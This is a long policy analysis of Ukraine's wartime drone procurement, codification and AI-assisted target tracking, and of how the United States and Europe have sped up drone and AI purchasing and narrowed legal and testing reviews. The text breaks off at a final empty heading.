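Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and now has more than 500. He says the number of electronic warfare companies grew from two to 200, and the number of ground robot makers from none to more than 100. He attributes this growth to opening markets and cutting bureaucracy. But demand also grew. According to StateWatch, four of the largest state buyers had 146 billion hryvnias for drones in 2024 and 178 billion in 2025. Companies would probably have entered such a market even under slower rules.

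The ministry also publishes how many types of weapons and equipment it has codified. The news site Censor.NET reproduces the series in *Defense Ministry approves 1,678 new models of weapons and equipment for use* (2026):

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 110 | 480 | 1,409 | 2,050 | 1,678 |
| Made in Ukraine | 60 | 295 | 1,051 | 1,427 | 1,530 |

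In the first eight months of 2026 the ministry codified 1,526 types, compared with 983 in the same months of 2025. Fewer than half were drones. The total includes 565 Ukrainian drones, 256 types of ammunition and 139 communications devices, according to *Ministry of Defense has codified 1,526 new models of military equipment* (2026). By 22 September the number of drone systems had reached 650, including 238 strike copters and 231 drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems*, 2026).

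This increase began before the March reform, though the reform may have helped to sustain it. The ministry's totals and percentages imply that it codified about 106 Ukrainian-made types a month in the first eight months of 2025, about 145 a month in the rest of that year and about 174 a month in the first eight months of 2026. These figures count types, so they do not measure how many drones reached the front or how well they worked there.

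### Who still checks

Since 1 January 2026, a single Defence Procurement Agency has bought the army's weapons, food, clothing and fuel, according to *Ukraine launches new stage of defense procurement reform* (2026). The ministry sets policy and oversees the agency, which also has a supervisory board. StateWatch describes how the agency buys drones. Staff collect offers from suppliers and have three working days to assess them, and a panel decides by the next working day whether to proceed. The agency then checks whether the factory can produce the order and repay its advance. A ministry directorate has one working day to confirm that the draft contract matches the approved list and budget.

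The minister says the agency's digital system, DOT-Chain, handles about 70% of the paperwork for weapons and other supplies. It includes a marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, where units can order drones. Digital records make later audits easier, and NACP wants the ministry to use them to collect reports from units on how well each drone performs.

*Підзвітність у системі оборонних закупівель України* (2026), a study of accountability by the think tank StateWatch, finds that audits mainly examine completed purchases, and that secrecy and direct contracts have weakened outside control. It also criticises the frequent changes to the rules and to the ministry, whose procurement department was completing its third reorganisation in six months. It recommends regular closed hearings in parliament at which the main buyers would explain their plans and any departures from them.

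According to NACP, the main danger was at the start of the process, when officials decide what the army needs. They had wide discretion and sometimes specified a particular product, which also determined the supplier. Under a March 2026 order, the ministry must instead base its requirements on technical specifications and battlefield results (NACP). StateWatch found that the list the ministry sends the agency does not have to include technical specifications, so someone could add them later to suit a favoured bidder.

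StateWatch proposes replacing the agency's panel with one authorised official, who would consult the relevant departments, rather than restoring every check. It argues that a panel takes time and spreads the blame if something goes wrong. It cites as a good example the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection, which spent 75 billion hryvnias on drones in 2024 without a panel.

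The largest drone corruption case described here also concerns that service. In October 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau and a specialised prosecutor's office completed an investigation into its purchases in May and September 2023, Censor.NET reports in *NABU and SAPO have completed their investigation*. Investigators allege that officials bought 5,100 foreign drones, made by DJI and Autel, at 60–90% above market prices, which lost the state 254 million hryvnias. The alleged organisers chose the winners in advance and used other companies they controlled to simulate competition. One request for an offer named a company that did not yet legally exist. Two officials and three businesspeople have been charged, but no court has yet ruled on the charges.

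The alleged loss is less than 1% of the 30 billion hryvnias that, according to *Corruption in defense sector*, the service received for drones in 2023. The loss estimate covers only the contracts that investigators examined, so it cannot show how common overpricing is. The case also doesn't prove StateWatch wrong about panels, since the service's current procedure dates from 2024. But it shows that a requirement to compare several offers may not help if the same people control all the bidders. An official who knew the market price could have spotted the problem before signing, whereas the bureau first announced the case more than two years after the purchases.

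The government has restored some competition by letting state buyers purchase Ukrainian drones through Prozorro, the state's electronic tendering system, in a closed mode that hides sensitive details from the public (Babel's *The government allowed the purchase of Ukrainian drones through Prozorro*). Competition can lower prices, but a buyer who cannot check quality may choose a fake because it is the cheapest offer. In May 2026, a National Guard soldier said that a car-parts dealer had won his unit's tender for drone batteries by cutting the price from 6,250 to 3,780 hryvnias each. He said the labels matched the specification, but the batteries contained cheaper cells that were prone to explode (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine binds a quarter of its economy to EU procurement rules*, 2026). If his account is accurate, a certificate from the supplier would have been as misleading as the labels,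 and only an independent test would have revealed the cheaper cells before the batteries were used.

### What ends with martial law

Martial law is still in force. On 26 October 2026, President Zelenskyy signed the latest extension, which runs from 31 October to 29 January 2027 (*Zelenskyy signs laws extending martial law and mobilization until January 29, 2027* (2026)). Parliament passed it with 293 votes in favor, its 21st such vote since the invasion (Kravchenko (2026), *The Verkhovna Rada extended martial law and mobilization for another 90 days*).

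| Measure | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Drone purchasing procedure under Resolution 1275 | With martial law |
| Codification of drones on the maker's documents | With martial law |
| Pilot for quick purchase and combat testing | With martial law |
| Cabinet's wartime rules for ordinary public purchases | 90 days after martial law ends |
| Defence Procurement Agency and DOT-Chain | No end date announced |
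| Public procurement law of May 2026 | Permanent, from early 2027 |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement* nevertheless calls the drone procedure of December 2024 "permanent". It was permanent compared with the experiment, because it removed the separate renewal deadline that the ministry complained had left manufacturers uncertain. But that deadline had also made the government decide from time to time whether the drone rules were working. Parliament now extends the rules automatically whenever it extends martial law, a form of serial extension in which it never votes on the rules themselves. A member who thinks manufacturers' certificates are unsafe can hardly vote against martial law during an invasion.

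If martial law ended in January, the drone procedure would end with it, and buyers would return to the defence procurement law, with its three-year plans and five-member panels. The Cabinet's rules for ordinary public purchases would continue for another 90 days, giving hospitals and councils time to adapt, but officials have described no such transition for drones. More than 500 companies and a large part of the army now rely on the quick route, so the government would have strong reasons to write parts of it into permanent law before martial law ended. StateWatch has suggested doing this by replacing the scattered resolutions with a wartime chapter in the defence procurement law. That would keep the quick route ready for the next emergency without making it the rule in peacetime.

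Reform of ordinary purchasing is further along. On 27 May 2026, parliament adopted a new public procurement law with 245 votes in favour and none against, and Zelenskyy signed it on 23 June. It implements EU Directive 2014/24/EU and takes effect nine months after publication. The Cabinet keeps its power to set special purchasing rules during martial law, but any new exception to competitive tendering will need a parliamentary committee's approval, according to Transparency International Ukraine. Over four years, the Cabinet had amended its wartime purchasing rules more than 45 times. Committee approval is a modest safeguard, but it requires someone outside the government to examine each new exception, which the votes on martial law do not.

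Foreign pressure helped produce this law. The European Union had made it a top recommendation for three years running, and the World Bank made more than $3 billion in support conditional on it. Ukraine has promised full alignment with the EU's procurement rules by September 2027. The law does not replace the drone procedure. The EU regulates purchases of weapons and sensitive security equipment separately, under Directive 2009/81/EC, and it is unclear how far Ukraine has got with matching legislation. In July 2026, when StateWatch published its study, it was still calling for a single act to govern wartime defence purchasing and wanted a working group of several government bodies to develop a common position.

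Even if the quick rules lapse, many of the products they admitted may remain. Neither the ministry's announcement of the March reform nor the government's announcement in November provided for retesting drones after the war. In 2026, a drone was worth buying on its maker's word because it might fly once and the alternative was to wait. The same drone could still be on the register when the army is choosing equipment to store for years and train conscripts with. The FDA faced a similar problem with medical devices after the pandemic and required manufacturers to apply for ordinary clearance if they wanted to keep selling them.

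## Decisions handed to software in Ukraine: target tracking and drone purchasing

Many of the drones that Ukraine buys under its fast-track rules can finish an attack without their pilot. Since March 2026, the Ministry of Defence has used a ranking based on combat data to decide which drones to buy. In both cases, a system makes or carries out a decision that a person used to make.

### Why jamming moves control into the drone

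The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, the most common small attack drone in Ukraine, steers it by radio while watching live video from its camera. Jammers transmit noise on the same frequencies. As the drone nears its target, it usually gets closer to the enemy's jammer and further from its pilot, so the noise is most likely to drown out the signal in the last seconds of the attack. Pilots typically choose the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian jammers tend to operate, according to the defence publisher Janes. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone.

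When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone can reliably hit a moving vehicle only if it can track the vehicle on its own. A fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, but the drone has to unwind it as it flies, which limits its range. According to the military newsletter Trench Art, onboard tracking reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

The gain in accuracy appears large. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80% and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 15% success rate means about seven drones per hit and a 75% rate means 1.3. But the study relies on interviews with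 military officials and manufacturers, who had reasons to present the technology favourably.

Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. That helps an army short of people, but it could also make the software hard to give up, because soldiers trained this way would need much more practice to fly the same attacks by hand.

The government did not have to suspend any rules to allow any of this. CSIS found that Ukraine had not defined autonomous weapons in law or policy, so engineers and units could add functions one at a time without crossing a legal threshold.

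### What the software does

People often call all of these drones "autonomous", although the software may perform any of four functions.

| Function | What the software does | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Finds the drone's position without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images | In use, especially on long-range drones |
| Target recognition | Marks objects in the video and suggests what they are | In use, mainly to help pilots |
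| Tracking after lock-on | Follows the object the pilot chose and steers the drone into it | In routine use |
| Choice of target | Searches an area and attacks what it finds, with nobody approving the particular target | No confirmed routine use |

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes long-range drones that follow roads, rivers and other landmarks to the target area, then analyse live video to recognise military equipment and adjust the final approach. Recognising a target is harder than tracking one. One product that CSIS examined can identify infantry, civilian cars and tanks, but decoys and bad weather can mislead such systems.

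The boundary between tracking a target and choosing one is less clear than it appears in the table. Janes describes the Hornet, an American-developed attack drone with a range of more than 200 km, as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the drone's guidance semi-autonomous (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a drone that can find and follow a vehicle may need only a different setting to attack it without human approval.

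Delegation is easiest to defend for interceptors, which attack other drones. Chomsky reports in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* that, according to the ministry, one Ukrainian system automates 95% of the process from launch to the destruction of a Shahed-type attack drone. The operator still selects the target and gives the command. If the software steers the interceptor into the wrong drone, the mistake is unlikely to kill anyone directly, although falling debris can.

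### The September 2026 test

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, tested automatic guidance from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the target twice in at most three attempts. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

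A common test is a real improvement on comparing manufacturers' own claims, but three attempts say little about any one product. If a system hits with probability *p*, it passes with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

A system that hits half the time therefore has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 60% of the time has a 65% chance. If all seven systems had hit only half the time, six or more would have passed in about 6% of such tests. As a group they are probably better than that, but the result doesn't show whether any particular system passed by luck.

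The results answer an earlier complaint from a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, who told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw" and struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. However, the published scenario mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles, so the test measured whether a drone could hit a vehicle, not whether it could tell which vehicle to hit. This limitation matters more if the drone had to acquire the vehicle by itself, as LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports.

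The ministry also claimed that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of 2026, and that Ukrainian forces used more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. It did not say how many strikes there were at the start or end of that period. The starting number may have been low, since CSIS reports that the forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones. The increase could also have come mostly from launching more drones, without any improvement in accuracy.

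Outside estimates are scarce. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance. RSIS cites analysts' assessment that mid-range drones made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The first figure comes from an unnamed insider and the second covers only one kind of target, so they support the claim of wide use but cannot confirm the tenfold increase.

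### When a person decides

The ministry said when it announced the test results that AI makes strikes more effective but a person still decides whether to strike. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri based partly on interviews in Ukraine, also found that human operators kept control over lethal decisions. This is probably true of most drones in use, if the decision means the moment when the pilot confirms the target.

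A pilot's control over the drone after confirming an attack depends on the radio link. One guidance module on sale to Ukrainian units draws rectangles around possible targets and waits for the operator to confirm the attack. It then guides the drone to the target even if communication fails, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. CSIS reports that operators can override autonomous functions, but an override sent by radio needs a working link, and the module is mainly meant to finish attacks without one.

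At 20 metres a second, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time an ambulance could pull up beside the target, or soldiers could climb out and surrender. Defenders of the technology can reply that artillery shells can't be recalled either, and that some anti-tank missiles have long steered themselves after launch. This is a good argument if the drone stays on the vehicle its pilot chose, but a weaker one if the tracker loses that vehicle behind smoke or trees and picks up another.

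Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), written for Ukraine's forces, recommend that people control both the selection of a target and the moment of attack. They also recommend that an autonomous system return, shut down or neutralise itself if it loses its link. A drone that keeps homing in on its target after losing its link does the opposite. But the guidelines define an autonomous system as one that can detect, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone whose pilot has already chosen the target arguably falls outside that definition, so the recommendation on lost links may not cover the function that Ukrainian units use most.

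The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a similar distinction since 2021. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict well enough, and to limit the rest, including by ensuring that a person can intervene in time. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention after activation. That would cover a drone that searches an area for soldiers, but generally not one that follows a vehicle its pilot picked.

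Ukraine may already have tried the first kind. In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut in mid-2024, programmed to find and attack targets in a set zone. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The international lawyer Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, urges caution because the report relies on one drone manufacturer's account. He also finds it odd that anyone would test a weapon without a video feed or data link to record how it performed.

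Sari thinks that, if the account is true, the absence of civilians would resolve part of the legal problem, because the operators could have checked the area before launch. The drones would still have had to verify that each target was lawful, which includes recognising wounded soldiers. They would also have had to recognise surrender, since the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. And they would have had to avoid excessive damage to civilian property, either by weighing it against the military gain or by holding back whenever they detected a risk.

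Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that the manufacturer wants them changed. The guidelines are more permissive. They recommend using autonomous systems only where forces know how many civilians are present and can intervene, but allow exceptions for imperative military necessity, even in densely populated areas.

### Legal review of new weapons

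Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This requirement applies in both peace and war, as Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, so martial law doesn't suspend it. Codification, which the government has shortened to ten working days, cannot replace this legal review because a drone can meet its specifications and still be unlawful to use in some places.

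The Geneva Call guidelines only recommend this review, although the protocol binds Ukraine. Forces may also have to repeat a review when they modify a weapon in the field, according to Articles of War's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War*. This is demanding for software, because Ukrainian companies fit guidance modules to existing drones and can quickly retrain their models on new combat data. An update might be obsolete before a full review of it is finished. A state could instead review the limits within which a model may change, and repeat the full review only when an update exceeds them.

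Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry write in Articles of War's *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025) that the ministry's report on the laws of war covers the legal review of new weapons. According to that report, legal advisers sign draft combat documents before the commander does. But a lawyer who approves a plan of attack may still know little about how often the drone's software mistakes one vehicle for another.

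### A ranking that chooses drones

The March 2026 order on purchasing delegates a different kind of decision. Units submit requests, and the General Staff turns them into a list of technical characteristics that names no model or manufacturer. A ranking then determines which products meet the need. The ministry reserves 80% of the money for models that the data show to be effective and 20% for new ones that units will test in combat. Kravchenko reports in *The Ministry of Defense is moving to automatic drone procurement* that Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the system will not generate a need for a drone that does not fly or hit targets.

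According to LB.ua, the ranking combines three kinds of data:

| Source | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| ePoints | Results on the battlefield |
| DOT-Chain and Brave1 Market | What units choose to buy themselves |
| DELTA and Mission Control | Analysis of how units use drones in combat |

Units earn ePoints by submitting video of their hits and can exchange the points for equipment. Their purchases are a useful second measure of drone quality, because soldiers who depend on a drone have a strong reason not to order a bad one.

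NACP, the anti-corruption agency, had recommended much of this approach. It supports ranking products because this gives officials less room to favour a particular one and requires them to consider combat results. A ranking does less to prevent overpricing like that alleged in the 2023 purchases, because a manufacturer that knows its model ranks first has little reason to offer a discount.

The order also moves discretion to whoever sets the formula. A simple count of hits would favour whatever the army already owns in large numbers. Suppose one model makes 1,000 flights and scores 200 hits, while another makes 100 flights and scores 50. A count would rank the first model higher, even though the second is two and a half times as likely to hit on each flight. To compare them fairly, the ministry needs a record of every flight, including failures, which crews have less reason to report.

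Units could distort the results even if every hit were real. They might pick targets that earn more points, or two crews might each claim the same vehicle. A crew that wanted more of its favourite drone could credit it with another model's hit. A model that the most skilled brigades prefer will also look better than it is, and manufacturers could exploit this by giving those brigades free samples. Checking video against flight records would catch some false claims, but to separate the drone's performance from the pilot's skill, the ministry would have to give competing models to similar units and compare the results.

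Such comparisons would also help with a problem that develops more slowly. When a drone ranks highly, the state buys more of it and units fly it more, so it gains more hits and data. Meanwhile, Russian forces learn to jam it, so last month's results may overstate how well it will work next month. The ministry can use the 20% reserved for new models to replace such drones, provided that new models can qualify for the main budget after a modest number of flights.

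The ranking will probably speed up the spread of automatic guidance as well. If AI-guided drones hit as often as CSIS's interviewees claim, they will rise in any ranking based on hits, and most of the money will go to them. The ministry wants this, but a ranking based on hits and sales would not penalise a drone for striking the wrong vehicle unless somebody recorded the mistake. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot usually loses the video too, so a second drone may have to film the strike to show what the first one hit.

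## Wartime methods copied in peacetime: drone and AI purchasing in the United States and Europe

The US Defense Department also ranks drones and buys from the top of the list, though its scores come from trials on American bases rather than combat. It uses this method without a declared emergency. American and European officials have shortened their purchasing reviews because they fear a future war would leave no time for reviews. The United States is not a pure peacetime case, since it has fought a war with Iran, but it began its push for cheap drones in 2023 with China in mind.

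### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Congressional Research Service found that only hundreds had appeared by August 2025 (cited in Responsible Statecraft). T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, said thousands more were on contract and called the result "mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). But Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official at the time, said the budget was too small and bureaucracy got in the way (AviationPros, *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones*). Replicator's supporters also argue that its real achievement was to change how the department buys (The Washington Times, 2025).

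If it did, later purchases should have gone faster. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew several restrictions on small drones, told the forces to treat them more like ammunition than aircraft, and let colonels and navy captains buy them directly. The Drone Dominance Program followed, with $1.1 billion for four main rounds of competition. In each round, soldiers fly the competing drones, and the Defense Department publishes a ranking and places orders with the top companies.

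| Purchase | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" of systems by August 2025 | Hundreds |
| Drone Dominance, round 1 | 30,000 drones within five months of March 2026 | 13,440 delivered by 25 August 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, round 2 | About 60,000 drones | Winners announced in September 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, round 2.5 | Up to 1,200 bomber drones | Trials postponed from October to November 2026 |

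The first-round figure comes from the programme's public tracker, which Roblin (2026) compared with the schedule in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Orders stood at 22,320, and only three of the 11 companies had finished their deliveries. In June, an official said the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) had already ordered 30,000 drones, but the tracker showed 20,000 that month, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026).

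Even so, 13,440 drones in about five months is much faster than hundreds in two years. This is partly because Replicator also bought larger weapons such as the Switchblade 600, while the first-round drones were small quadcopters that cost about $5,000 each.

The main cause of the delay was probably a shortage of parts. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones from cheap Chinese motors, batteries and chips, which American law largely bars from military drones. Hegseth could withdraw his own department's policies, but he could not waive that law or create an American drone motor industry in five months. Roblin notes that officials knew about the shortage and placed the orders partly to encourage companies to make the parts.

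The department ran many flight tests. In the second round, soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*), an average of about 81 flights per model, compared with at most three attempts per product in Ukraine's September test of automatic guidance. Part of each run took place after dark, and separate trials exposed the drones to electronic warfare (ExecutiveGov, *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*).

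Officials said that all 11 second-round models tested at long distance had reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round had reached 10 km. The drones probably improved, but the two figures are not comparable, because the second-round companies had already passed a qualifying contest with 49 entrants and only some of their models took the long-distance test.

The US Army has also opened an online marketplace where units order drones and soldiers review them, much like the one Ukrainian units use. More than $850 million had passed through it by the autumn of 2026, AviationPros reports, but the Army itself had bought only 450 small drones there. Reviews based on so few purchases are of little use to other buyers.

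### Acting as if at war

Hegseth applied the same approach to AI in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which in AI usually means that a system does not fully pursue the goals its users intend.

The memorandum creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" it lists include testing, certification, contracting and the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks. The department must also be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and suppliers' ability to meet this schedule becomes a primary purchasing criterion. A month leaves little time to test a model on military tasks, so the department will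 depend more on tests by the company that sells it. One project would use AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so some of these models could influence decisions to use force.

An FDA emergency authorization requires a formal finding that an emergency exists or may arise, and Ukraine's drone rules end with martial law. The American memorandum justifies its shortcuts by a comparison with war, so there is no emergency whose end would make them obsolete. It also has no expiry date, so it remains in force until someone decides to withdraw it, which a later secretary could do with another memorandum.

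The memorandum also gave the department 180 days to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to its contracts for AI services. The clause conflicted with the terms on which some companies sold their models. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits on military use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

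The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use a tool. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. A company's terms are a weak safeguard because the company can change them or a competitor can offer looser ones. But the new clause removes this safeguard without adding a legal limit.

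On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a similar memorandum on counter-drone weapons. Officials who refuse a request to use one must now give signed reasons, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Some of these changes remove waste, such as the rule that one service may no longer repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use. The memorandum also allows interim or time-limited approvals only where tests show a low or manageable risk. The duty to explain a refusal is more worrying, because an official with doubts may find it easier to approve the weapon than to justify refusing it.

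### Autonomous weapons and the people who check them

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023)). It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Drones that follow a target their pilot has picked, which is the function Ukrainian units use most, generally count as semi-autonomous and are exempt from this senior review.

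On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. According to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, the memorandum was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it also requires an annual review of the directive. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited human judgement.

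It is hard to say how much of a barrier the directive was. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The department may not have been building any weapons that qualified, or developers may have designed theirs to avoid the review. If developers were avoiding it, the review limited autonomy without ever rejecting a weapon, and narrowing it could change what companies build. Part of the difficulty is how the department defines autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms rather than replacing them.

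A government can also weaken a check by keeping the rule but cutting the staff who apply it. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 to judge independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The legal duty to test remains, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to 46, saying that the office duplicated work done elsewhere.

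A separate office that promotes the department's guidelines on responsible AI has a similar problem. It had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in October (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not follow the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole, and some were at an early stage. But the uncertainty about monitoring matters because any policy of fielding systems first and correcting them later depends on someone looking for faults.

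### Europe and the trade in Ukrainian drones

European governments have relied more on legislation. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a "defence readiness omnibus", a package of changes to EU law that would give authorities 60 days to decide on permits for defence projects. It would also raise the value above which EU defence-purchasing rules apply to supply and service contracts from €443,000 to €900,000, which would exempt more small contracts.

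Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published the same month, set time limits for signing contracts: two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. The limits do not themselves remove any checks, because officials could meet them either by starting reviews earlier or by reviewing less.

Germany had already relaxed its purchasing rules in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A temporary law let military buyers place one large order instead of dividing the work into lots that smaller companies could win, as the rules normally required. The law was due to expire at the end of 2026, so ministers had to decide what would follow it, and in July 2025 the cabinet approved a broader successor.

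Ukraine is now also exporting the drones that came through its own fast-track rules. An export procedure that took effect on 8 July 2026 lets companies sell military products with less review to countries that have signed a "Drone Deal", an agreement to cooperate on unmanned systems or other defence technology. Nine countries had signed by that date, including five EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and the Netherlands. The procedure cuts the review time for an application from 90 days to 30 (Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports*). If the security agencies do not reply in time, they are treated as having approved the application.

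The procedure covers only products that the Ukrainian forces have adopted or the ministry has codified. Codification now rests largely on the maker's own documents and test results, so it does not by itself prove that a drone works in combat. A buyer in Denmark should also ask for combat records.

The state charges exporters 20% of the value of finished goods and 30% of the value of components, so it has a financial reason to continue the trade. But the quick export route, like the purchasing rules, applies only during martial law (Baker McKenzie). Drone makers have a reason to lobby for a permanent route, since their sales at home will probably fall when the war ends.

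The United States was not among the nine countries, yet about half of the 17 companies the Pentagon invited to its bomber-drone trials had Ukrainian origins. The trials were part of a programme meant to buy "without bureaucratic delay". The Pentagon postponed them from October to November 2026, partly because Ukrainian staff had to wait for visas from an American consular office outside the programme's control. The Pentagon said export controls and shipping were not in themselves a factor, although manufacturers had complained about both (Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies* (2026)).

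### Rapid purchasing for Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States had built and dismantled fast purchasing channels within the previous two decades. In 2002, the Army set up the Rapid Equipping Force, a small unit that bought or adapted existing products for soldiers in the field. One of its first purchases was a robot to search caves in Afghanistan. In 2006, the Pentagon created the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to counter roadside bombs, which were killing more American troops in Iraq than any other weapon.

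The largest rapid purchase was of mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect a blast from below. Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005. In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the department's top purchasing priority, and the military eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $40 billion. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that Marine Corps officials had not developed a plan to meet the 2005 request or presented it to the council that could have approved it. So the request stalled for two years mainly because officials gave it low priority, which a waiver of purchasing rules would not have fixed.

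The Government Accountability Office (GAO) judged the vehicle programme more favourably than JIEDDO, the counter-bomb organisation. In 2009, the GAO credited the programme's speed to proven technology, few requirements and orders from several competing companies. The forces also kept testing the vehicles during production. The GAO found JIEDDO harder to assess because the Pentagon had no complete list of its counter-bomb projects. In 2012, the GAO identified more than 1,300 across the department, some of them overlapping. A year earlier, it had found at least 31 bodies managing urgent requests from the field.

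Officials and economists also disagree about whether the vehicles were worth their price. Gates credited them with saving thousands of lives. In 2012, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in units with different vehicles and concluded that the mine-resistant vehicles had saved no more lives than cheaper armoured ones. The Pentagon rejected their analysis. Commanders may have sent the best-protected vehicles on the most dangerous routes, which would make those vehicles look less effective than they were.

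The fast purchasing channels mostly closed after the wars. The Pentagon moved JIEDDO's successor into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2016, and the Army closed the Rapid Equipping Force in 2021 as it shifted its focus to possible wars with Russia or China. The military kept some of the mine-resistant vehicles, scrapped others and gave hundreds to American police departments.

The legal shortcuts outlasted the organisations. Congress kept the Pentagon's authority for urgent purchases, and in 2015 it added a faster route for prototypes that skips much of the usual process for setting requirements. American demobilisation after 1945 seems to have followed the same pattern.

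To give the new methods a more durable organization, Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law. The president may create a command himself, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate bill would also give a similar command authority over operational testing (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Such a command would be much harder to close than the Rapid Equipping Force, and it could judge weapons bought with its own budget.

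### Whether to wait for a war

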